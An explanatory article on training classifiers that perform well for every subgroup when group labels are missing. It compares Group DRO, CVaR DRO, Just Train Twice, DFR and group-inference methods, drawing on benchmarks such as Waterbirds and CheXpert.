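# Robust learning without subgroup labels, and whether predicted groups can stand in for them

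## Worst-group failure and why group labels go missing

A machine-learning model has group robustness if it works well for every part of a population, not only on average. A classifier that reads chest X-rays or sorts online comments can have high overall accuracy and still fail on one kind of patient or comment. Several training methods try to prevent this by prioritising the part of the data on which the model does worst. The best known, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), requires a group label for each training example, which hospitals, companies and researchers often don't have. One remedy is to have a second model predict the groups, such as each patient's age band or the quality of each image, and to train with these predictions in place of recorded labels. Whether this protects the real groups has to be tested, and much of the evidence so far comes from medical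 imaging.

### How a high average hides a failing group

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ (an image, for instance) with a class label $y_i$ (what the image shows). A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is on one example. ERM picks the parameters with the lowest average loss:

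$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Every example has the same weight, $1/n$, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data has 1% of the weight.

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues' *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A group (or subgroup) is a part of the data defined by an attribute, often crossed with the class label, for which performance is measured separately. Crossing bird type with background gives four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

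*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports an ERM model's accuracy in each group. The shares in the table follow from the 95/5 split and from waterbirds making up 23% of the training images.

| Group | Share of training images | Test accuracy under ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 73% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | about 22% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | about 4% | 73.3% |
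| Waterbird on land | about 1% | 72.6% |

Weighted by those shares, the four accuracies average 97.3%. The model misclassifies more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land, but fixing all of those errors would raise the average by only about 0.3 points. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after a single pass through the training data, the average was still 93.8%, even though accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%.

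The cause is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the class label that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly, so ERM does little to favour a model that uses the bird. Training error may not reveal the problem. Under standard settings, the ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified every Waterbirds training image, including the 56 rare ones, but only 60.0% of new images from the worst group.

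Worst-group accuracy (WGA) puts a number on this failure. It is the accuracy of the group on which the model does worst:

$$\text{WGA}(\theta) = \min_{g}\ \Pr\left[f_\theta(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\right]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction. For the model in the table it is 72.6%. The figure depends on the list of groups. Splitting a group into finer ones can lower the WGA or leave it where it was, but never raise it, because the accuracy of a group is a weighted mean of the accuracies of its parts. A good WGA is therefore good only for the groups that somebody thought to list.

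The list was easy to make for Waterbirds because its creators knew which background they had pasted into each image. In other datasets, a group label, which identifies the group an example belongs to, normally comes from metadata. Metadata are recorded facts about an example other than its input and class label, such as age, sex, device or site. When a model fails on a subtype that the metadata don't record, the result is a hidden stratification. For example, a model might detect a disease well overall but miss a rare, dangerous form of it, and this failure would not appear in any table of results if every form shared one disease label.

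Waterbirds is artificial, but similar gaps turn up in data that nobody built for the purpose. These datasets recur in the research on the subject (the ERM results are from Liu and colleagues):

- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, which correlates with gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. ERM averages 95.6% and gets 47.2% on blond men.
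- CivilComments consists of online comments, toxic or not. Toxicity correlates with mentions of eight demographic identities. ERM averages 92.6%, with 57.4% in the worst group.
- CheXpert is a large collection of chest X-rays with diagnoses. An extended version, CheXpert Plus, adds detailed metadata.
- HAM10000 consists of images of skin lesions.
- BRSET consists of retinal photographs from clinics.
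- mBRSET is its counterpart from handheld cameras.

### Three uses of group labels

Group labels can be used at three points, and a project may have them at one but not another. Much confusion about methods that work "without group labels" comes from not distinguishing these points.

Training requires more group labels than any other use. A method such as Group DRO needs a group label on every training example to decide how much weight to give that example. The trained model doesn't need the label to make predictions, and Sagawa and colleagues assume that the group is known during training but not when the model classifies a new image.

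Group labels also matter for model selection. Anyone who trains a network has to choose a learning rate, a number of passes through the data and other settings, and does so by comparing candidate models on validation data, which are examples held back from training. If the models are compared by average accuracy, the one chosen may well fail the rare group. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in their own method, Just Train Twice, which uses no group labels in training. It reached a WGA of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA when settings were chosen by validation WGA, but 62.5% and 40.6% when they were chosen by average accuracy. The lower figures are worse than well-tuned ERM achieves on the same data. The same change reduced the WGA of a rival method, Learning from Failure, from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds. So these methods train without group labels but still depend heavily on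 them for choosing settings. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about methods described as "group-agnostic" in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*.

Model selection needs far fewer labels than training. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 images without lowering worst-group accuracy (86.9%), though halving it again reduced accuracy to 76.0%. The figure of 119 is probably too optimistic, because Sagawa and colleagues had built the validation set so that each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which they could do only because they controlled how the images were made. A random sample of 119 images with the training set's proportions would contain one or two waterbirds on land, too few to choose between models.

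The third use is the final audit, which measures the finished model's performance on each group, using test data before release or real cases after it. Without group labels, WGA cannot be computed. Experiments that imitate missing labels almost always still use the labels for this audit. Gourabathina and colleagues, for example, compare methods when the developer knows all, some or none of the relevant groups, but they score every result with the full set of labels. This is the right way to run an experiment, but a hospital without those labels could adopt the winning method and have no way to check whether it had worked on its own patients.

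### Why the labels are missing

Group labels are often missing because nobody collected them. Labelling CivilComments meant marking every identity each comment mentions, which is slow and expensive. For medical data, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites privacy and the time and staff needed to collect metadata. Even a richly annotated dataset can lack the labels a study needs. The paper used CheXpert Plus, which has more than 80 annotated factors. But when the researchers began to suspect that pacemakers were misleading their model, they had to use another team's annotations, which covered 200 of their 22,281 test images.

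Privacy law limits what developers may use even where records exist. EU data-protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. The National Law Review's list of these includes racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health data, several of which auditors would want when checking for bias. The EU AI Act at first allowed only providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems to process such data to detect bias, and only where strictly necessary. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems, according to a summary from the Council of the EU. According to Mondaq, the EU's data-protection bodies objected in January 2026 that the permission should stay limited to cases of strict necessity where the risk from bias is serious enough.

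The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, has been in force since late July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes it as extending the legal basis for some bias-detection work. The new Article 4a permits the processing of sensitive data "on an exceptional basis", in the words of Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems may process such data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. This helps developers who already hold the records, but not a hospital that never asked its patients about their ethnicity. On a plain reading, the condition about other data also means that developers would have a weaker case for using the real attribute if they could show that a less sensitive stand-in reveals the bias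 just as well.

Other labels exist during research but are no longer available by the time the product reaches its users. The most cited figures come from a 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, which covered 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between 1995 and 2023. According to Bissoto and colleagues, the review found information on race or ethnicity for under 4% of the devices, on socioeconomic factors for under 1% and on age subgroups for under 19%. Reporting has since improved. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, reviewed the 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found race or ethnicity reported in 15.5% of the summaries and sex in 43.5%.

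These counts cover only what manufacturers disclosed, and manufacturers may know more. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which found that 95.5% of devices had no reported demographics, notes that public summaries may omit material the FDA saw. Some of the missing labels are presumably in company files, but that hardly helps a hospital that wants to audit a device. Even when the demographics of the test patients are reported, they don't show how well the device performed on each group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that no approved product in Japan reported its performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products did break results down by scanner manufacturer, and one lung-nodule detector's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) ranged from 65% on one make to 69% on another.

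Many research papers also omit this information. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that, of the AI studies published in highly cited ophthalmology journals from 2020 to 2023, 58.6% reported patients' sex or gender and 35.8% reported their race, ethnicity or ancestry. A team reusing such data for group-robust training would often have to start without group labels.

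The hardest case is when the metadata are present but describe the wrong thing. Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on CheXpert Plus. Its sensitivity was 0.48 for men and 0.46 for women, so an audit by sex would have found almost no gap. Sensitivity varied more with the direction of the X-ray beam, from 0.59 when the beam passed from back to front to 0.46 when it passed from front to back. Radiologists prefer the back-to-front view because the opposite direction magnifies the outline of the heart. Accuracy on the two views differed by only two points, so the choice of measure can hide a gap, just as the choice of groups can. The researchers also note that when chest X-ray models do show differences between the sexes, the cause is often something correlated with sex, such as tubes and other support devices in the image. Clustering the images by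 machine instead of by recorded attribute produced groups with accuracy as low as 0.61, compared with 0.80 for the worst recorded group. However, the clustering used the model's own predictions, which makes it easier to find clusters full of errors.

A grouping that fits the cause of failure today may also stop fitting it later. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the clinically relevant groups shifted with new variants, vaccination, earlier infection and changes in treatment. A hospital labelling its patients in spring 2020 could not have recorded vaccination status, because there was no vaccine yet.

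## How Group DRO uses group labels, and what is left without them

How much a missing group label hurts performance depends on how the training method uses it. Group DRO uses the labels to determine which losses to average together.

### The objective

ERM averages the loss over all training examples. Group DRO averages it within each group and then looks for the model whose highest group average is as low as possible. If $g_i$ is the group label of example $i$ and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$, the objective is

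$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Dividing by $n_g$ removes the effect of group size, so on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land have as much influence on the maximum as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Suppose that 95% of the training examples belong to a majority group and 5% to a minority, and we must choose between two models. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the majority and 0.9 on the minority, which averages $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.14$. Model B has losses of 0.25 and 0.3, which average about 0.25 with the same weights. ERM selects A because its average loss is lower. Group DRO selects B because its worst-group loss is 0.3, compared with 0.9 for A.

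Sagawa and colleagues also write the objective with a weight $q_g$ for each group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst choice of $q$ puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The two forms therefore give the same answer. The weights can also represent each group's share of cases when the model is in use. If the minority grew from 5% to 50% of cases, model A's average loss would rise from 0.14 to 0.5, but model B's would rise only from 0.25 to 0.275. Group DRO therefore protects against any change in how common the groups are.

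Group DRO does not protect against changes inside a group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that a small group's training examples may represent the group badly. A low training loss on those examples is then weak evidence that the model will do well on the rest of the group.

### The algorithm, with a worked example

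The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues adjusts the weights and the model in turn. It starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Compute each group's average loss $L_g$ on the current batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

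(The formal version processes one example at a time and updates only the weight of that example's group.) The first step needs group labels to determine which losses belong to which $L_g$.

With model A's losses and a step size of 1, the first round looks like this:

| Group | Share of data | Loss | Old weight | Old weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.31 |
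| Minority | 5% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.230 | 0.69 |

The minority's weight is spread over far fewer examples, so each of them now counts about 42 times as much as a majority example. Under ERM, they would count equally. If the losses stayed the same, a second round would move the weights to 0.17 and 0.83. In real training, the minority's loss falls as the model fits it better, the majority's may rise, and the weights stop moving when the two losses are equal. A smaller step size makes the shift more gradual. At 0.01, the weights would take 100 rounds to reach 0.31 and 0.69.

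An earlier algorithm for the same objective picked the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm adds less than 5% to training time. They prove that it converges when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), and that the guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for neural networks is experimental.

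Weights that respond to loss also have an advantage over fixed weights. Group resampling, for example, draws examples from every group with equal probability, which would keep both weights at 0.5 in the worked example. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured a WGA of 88.0% for resampling and 91.4% for Group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 83.3% and 88.9%. The gap was larger on MultiNLI, where the model reads pairs of sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" correlate with contradiction in this dataset. Group DRO reached 77.7%, while resampling got 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%. The researchers suspect that resampling gave the rarest group too much weight and the others too little.

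However, responding to loss can go wrong if a group is hard to predict. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, consider patients who have had different medical tests. If one group's tests contain little information about the outcome, its loss will stay high whatever the model does, and Group DRO will keep adding weight to it. They propose comparing groups by excess loss, the gap between a group's current loss and the best loss achievable for it. Suppose the best achievable losses in the worked example were 0.02 for the majority and 0.85 for the minority. The excess losses would then be 0.08 and 0.05, and the weights would shift towards the majority. But estimating the best achievable loss means training a separate model on each group, which also requires group labels. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally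 Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) describes the simpler remedy of minimising the average loss of the several worst groups, so that one hard-to-predict group doesn't determine the result.

### Why large networks also need regularisation

Group DRO has almost no further effect once every group's training loss is close to zero. All the factors $\exp(\eta L_g)$ are then close to 1, so the group weights barely change, and the model has little loss left to reduce. Large networks easily reach this state because they can memorise their training images.

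The remedy is regularisation, meaning any restraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. One was a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and so discourages large parameters; on Waterbirds they raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. WGA on test images changed as follows:

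| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ERM worse because a network that can't fit everything has to get some training examples wrong, and under ERM these are mostly the rare ones. With the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was only 35.7% even on the training images, while group DRO's was 97.5%. The benefit therefore comes from combining group DRO with regularisation, and a team that tried either alone could easily conclude that it didn't work. The type of regularisation also matters, since a stronger penalty didn't help the language model trained on MultiNLI but early stopping did.

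Models still overfit small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which raises the loss more for small groups and so leads the algorithm to give them more weight. WGA on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy dropped from 96.6% to 93.7%. If $C$ is too large, the small groups improve at the expense of the large ones. The researchers chose among these settings by validation WGA, so Group DRO in practice needs group labels on the validation data as well as the training data.

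### One group, random groups and class labels

Without recorded groups, a developer could put every example into one group. The highest group loss is then the average loss over all the data, so Group DRO becomes ERM.

Random groups do no better. If a coin toss assigns each example in the worked example to one of two groups, both groups will contain about 95% majority and 5% minority examples, so both have an expected loss of 0.14. The algorithm multiplies both weights by $\exp(0.14)$, about 1.15, then divides by their sum, which returns them to 0.5, so the model trains on the ordinary average. In a finite dataset, one random group will have a slightly higher loss by chance, and the weights may drift towards it, but this doesn't help the minority because that group has nearly the same mix as the whole dataset. Making the random groups unequal in size doesn't help either, because the expected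 loss is still 0.14 in each. Group DRO needs groups that differ in how well the model performs on them. Predicted groups fall somewhere between these random groups and the true ones.

Class labels are still available when group labels are not, and balancing the classes can raise WGA surprisingly far. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic comments in CivilComments gives about the same WGA as Group DRO. Gourabathina and colleagues took a network that ERM had trained on CheXpert and retrained its final classifier with balanced classes. WGA rose from 41.7% to 74.6%, although average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.3%. Rare classes apparently cause much of the poor WGA on these two datasets. On CelebA, the same retraining raised WGA only from 57.6% to 69.6%, well short of the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got from Group DRO.

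### Labels for a few examples

A hospital that can't label tens of thousands of images by group might manage a few hundred. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use these few labels efficiently with a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR first trains a network by ERM, without group labels. It then discards the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction, and trains a new one on a small set in which every group is equally common. This set contains all the labelled examples of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.

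This works because ERM networks often learn the right features but give them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a Waterbirds network on birds with a plain grey background. Its WGA was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the original photographs, so it could recognise the birds well when the background wasn't misleading. With a new last layer, WGA on the original task reached 92.9%, slightly above the published figure for Group DRO, and on CelebA it was 88.3%, slightly below. But DFR can't supply a feature the network never learned. In one artificial test, a simple digit and a harder photograph always indicated the same class, and the network's features contained too little information about the photograph for a new last layer to use.

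DFR still depends on its few labels. Gourabathina and colleagues also report a version that used no group information. Its WGA was 73.7% on CelebA and 63.8% on MultiNLI, where ERM's was 66.4%.

### Labels for only some of the groups

The recorded groups may also leave out one that matters. Gourabathina and colleagues prove a result about this case, their Proposition 3.3. Take a population that divides into two or more groups, leave one of them out, and run Group DRO on the rest. For at least one choice of the omitted group, at least one of two things is true:

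- The ERM model is already optimal for the incomplete objective, so Group DRO can't improve on it even for the worst of the known groups.
- Some model that is optimal for the incomplete objective has a higher loss on the omitted group than the ERM model has.

ERM finds the model with the lowest average loss, so with two groups, any model that does better than ERM's on the known group must do worse on the omitted one. In the worked example, a model with a loss of 0.08 on the majority and 1.5 on the minority would average 0.151, so ERM would choose model A, which averages 0.14. If the minority were omitted, group DRO would compare only the majority losses, 0.08 and 0.1, and would choose the model that is worse for the minority.

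With three or more groups, helping the worst known group may raise the loss of another known group whose loss was lower, while the omitted group may be unaffected or even benefit. This is why the proposition is only an existence result. It guarantees that one of the two outcomes holds for some group, but not that every omitted group suffers, and it doesn't quantify the harm. The second outcome also requires only that *some* optimal model is worse for the omitted group, and training might arrive at a different one.

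The same paper's experiments are more encouraging than the proposition. The researchers gave each method one known attribute but measured WGA over all groups, including combinations with hidden attributes. On CheXpert, Group DRO reached about 70% whether the known attribute was race or gender, compared with 41.7% for ERM. But retraining the classifier with balanced classes, which used the known attribute only to choose settings, reached about 71%, so the group labels probably contributed little to the gain. On CivilComments, Group DRO scored between 62.9% and 66.7%, depending on which identity was known, and the class-balanced classifier scored between 61.5% and 63.1%. It is unclear how much either method improves on ERM there, because ERM scored 48.0% in this experiment and 63.2% in the paper's others. These results give little evidence that using incomplete groups usually does harm, or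 that it protects the groups left out.

### CVaR DRO: the worst examples instead of the worst group

If every example were its own group, Group DRO would minimise the single highest loss in the dataset, and one wrong label could dominate training. CVaR DRO lies between this extreme and ERM. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. With the losses sorted from highest, $\ell_{(1)}$, to lowest, $\ell_{(n)}$, and $\alpha n$ a whole number,

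$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} \ell_{(i)}(\theta)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ERM. The formula uses no group labels, but it limits the average loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. A group of $\alpha n$ examples can't have a higher average loss than the $\alpha n$ worst examples. A larger group can't either, because its average loss is at most that of the same number of worst examples, and that average doesn't rise as more examples are included. This property covers groups that nobody has named, and *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) bases a definition of fairness on it.

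If every minority example in the worked example has a loss of 0.9, the worst 5% of examples are the minority, and the CVaR at $\alpha$ = 5% is 0.9. If $\alpha$ is 10%, half of the worst examples come from the majority, and the CVaR is 0.5. That is lower than the minority's loss, so the guarantee no longer covers the minority. If $\alpha$ is too small, a few unusual examples determine the result. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) argues that $\alpha$ has to be close to the size of the smallest group, which a developer can't look up without group labels.

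The larger problem is that a high loss can have several causes, including a wrong label. If 2% of all examples in the worked example were majority examples with wrong labels, each with a loss of 3, the worst 5% would consist of these plus three-fifths of the minority. CVaR DRO would then put 40% of its weight on wrongly labelled examples and ignore the rest of the minority. Group DRO would hardly be affected, because it averages the loss within each group. The wrong labels would raise the majority's average only to about 0.16, so the minority's 0.9 would still be the maximum. CVaR DRO can't dilute the errors this way because it has no groups to average within. The problem also tends to grow during training, because a model's loss on a wrongly labelled example rises as it gets better at recognising the true class.

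*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), which used a close relative of CVaR DRO to protect unknown minorities, warned that noisy data would substantially loosen the guarantee. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *DORO* on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR DRO had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and its accuracy was unstable during training. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time taking out the 200 with the highest loss under ERM, and CVaR DRO became stable and accurate. This alone doesn't prove that the removed examples were errors, since some may have been difficult but correct. But when the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, CVaR DRO deteriorated badly and ERM only slightly.

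Their solution, DORO, discards the highest losses in each batch and minimises the CVaR of the rest. This improved results on COMPAS. However, the user has to guess how much to discard, and DORO will also discard a minority whose losses are as high as those of the mislabelled examples.

CVaR DRO also has trouble when the data are correctly labelled. Liu and colleagues tracked which Waterbirds examples made up the worst fraction during training. Waterbirds on land were never more than about 10% of that fraction, which at times contained as few as 20% of all the waterbirds on land. The selection also changed constantly, because each update lowered the loss on the examples just chosen and left others with the highest loss. CVaR DRO's WGA was 75.9%, only a little above ERM's 72.6%, and it fell to 62.0% when Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy.

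Gourabathina and colleagues more recently tested CVaR DRO with no group labels for training or for choosing settings, and the results were mixed. It beat ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert but not on the other four datasets, although the difference on CivilComments was trivial. The worst case was MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, where its WGA was 38.3%, against 72.1% for ERM. With group labels on the validation data, CVaR DRO reached 76.2% there.

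### Where each method needs group labels

The table shows which labels each method uses and its WGA when its settings were chosen with group-labelled validation data. It includes Just Train Twice, which finds the training examples that a first model gets wrong and gives them extra weight when training a second model. The figures for Group DRO and group resampling are from Sagawa and colleagues, those for DFR from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the rest from Liu and colleagues.

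| Method | Group labels on training data | Group labels on validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Every example | To choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Group resampling | Every example | To choose settings | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| DFR | None | To retrain the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Just Train Twice | None | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
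| CVaR DRO | None | To choose settings, including $\alpha$ | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% |

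## Inferring groups from a model's errors and features

CVaR DRO reselects its high-loss examples at every update. Other methods use a trained model's errors or internal features to infer which examples probably belong to a neglected group, without anyone naming an attribute in advance. They work if the first model has failed in one particular way, and most of the published results also depend on group-labelled validation data.

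### Errors as a sign of group membership

Just Train Twice needs only inputs and class labels for training:

1. Train a first model by ERM and stop after $T$ steps.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies. They form the error set $E$.
3. Train a second model, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

The second model is the output. It minimises

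$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ERM. The early stop matters because a network that has memorised its training images makes no errors on them, which leaves $E$ empty. Liu and colleagues got a high WGA on Waterbirds when they trained the first model for 40 to 60 epochs, and a lower one outside that range.

They also compared the Waterbirds error set with the true groups. In the table, the last column is the product of the two before it.

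| Group | Share of training images | Frequency in error set relative to training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 73% | 0.02 times | about 1% |
| Waterbird on water | about 22% | 2.40 times | about 53% |
| Landbird on water | about 4% | 6.97 times | about 27% |
| Waterbird on land | about 1% | 15.92 times | about 19% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that these images are in the error set because waterbirds in general are fairly rare. Removing them from the error set lowered WGA from 86.7% to 80.7%, so upweighting them helped. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group left WGA almost unchanged at 86%. WGA apparently depends on the mix of groups in the error set rather than on the particular images.

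The error set was less favourable on MultiNLI, where the worst group made up 2.2% of it, compared with 1.0% of the training data, and Just Train Twice raised WGA by only 4.7 points. Averaged over four datasets, the method closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, a strong result in 2021. This seems to be partly because it keeps the error set fixed. When the researchers recomputed the set every 10 passes, which makes the method more like CVaR DRO, WGA on Waterbirds fell to 77.1%.

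Learning from Failure, an earlier method, trains its two models side by side. Liu and colleagues describe how it works. If the first model gives the correct class a probability of $p$, its loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, $-\log p$, this multiplies each example's influence on the parameters by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example at $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its influence and one at $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. The first model therefore gets better at what it already does well and neglects the rest. The second model, which is the output, gives each example the weight

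$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the ordinary losses of the first and second models. Suppose the second model is still undecided and gives every correct class a probability of 0.5. An example on which the first model gives 0.9 gets a weight of 0.13, and one on which it gives 0.1 gets 0.77. In the 2021 tests, Learning from Failure scored below Just Train Twice on all four datasets, and on CivilComments it was barely better than ERM (58.8% against 57.4%).

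### From errors and features to explicit groups

Neither method produces a list of groups that another training method could use, but EIIL, introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021), does. It divides the training data into two environments, a term the paper uses interchangeably with groups. EIIL takes as input the training data with class labels and a reference model, usually trained with ERM.

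1. Freeze the reference model and give each training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 instead of environment 2.
2. Adjust these probabilities until the reference model's features predict the class as differently as possible in the two environments.
3. Train a new model on the inferred environments, using Group DRO or invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM looks for features from which the same prediction rule is best in every environment.

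The second step looks for the worst violation of the condition

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2]$$

where $\Phi(x)$ stands for the features and $h$ for any value they can take. Suppose the reference model for Waterbirds uses only the background. The worst violation then puts every image whose background matches the bird into one environment and every mismatch into the other. Water always means a waterbird in the first and always a landbird in the second, so IRM has to give up the background as a feature.

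Creager and colleagues prove that a reference model relying only on the spurious feature produces the strongest possible contrast. A model that uses a mixture of features may still give useful environments, as it did on Waterbirds, but this is not guaranteed. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists EIIL's published WGA as 78.7% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 67.0% on CivilComments. The settings for all three results were chosen using group-labelled validation data.

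Clustering is another way to get explicit groups. GEORGE, from Sohoni and colleagues' *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), trains a model by ERM, clusters its features within each class, and uses the clusters as the groups for Group DRO. For example, a disease label that covers two visually distinct forms might split into two clusters. ExMap (2024) clusters explanation maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each prediction. If a model classified some images by the background and others by the bird, their maps should differ. The clusters then serve as group labels for another method, such as retraining the last layer. Both methods output numbered clusters, and a person has to look at the examples to find out what those in each cluster have in common.

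### Identical data, opposite spurious features

All these methods try to find the spurious feature from inputs and class labels alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions or information. Their example has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a class label $Y$, each of which is 0 or 1. The data contain four kinds of example:

| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
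|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only $X_1$ | 11.25% |
| Only $X_2$ | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two different processes could have produced these data, each by pooling two equally large environments:

- $X_1$ is the invariant feature and matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. $X_2$ is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- $X_2$ is the invariant feature and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments. $X_1$ is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

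Once the environments are pooled, $X_1$ matches 75% of the time and $X_2$ 85% of the time under either process. The matches are independent, so both features match in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ of cases, and the other rows follow in the same way. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data has to give the same answer for both processes, so it will be wrong for one of them. Anyone who knew the environments could check which feature's match rate changed between environments.

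Inferring the environments doesn't solve this problem. If we divide the pooled data by whether $X_2$ matches the label, $X_1$ matches 75% of the time in both parts and looks perfectly stable, while $X_2$ always matches in one part and never matches in the other. If we divide by whether $X_1$ matches, $X_2$ looks stable at 85% and $X_1$ looks spurious. The same data allow both divisions, and EIIL will choose the one that makes whichever feature its reference model uses look spurious.

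Lin and colleagues prove a general version of the example. Whenever the spurious features are related to the label, some other division of the features into invariant and spurious produces the same distribution of inputs and labels. That division counts at least part of what was spurious as invariant.

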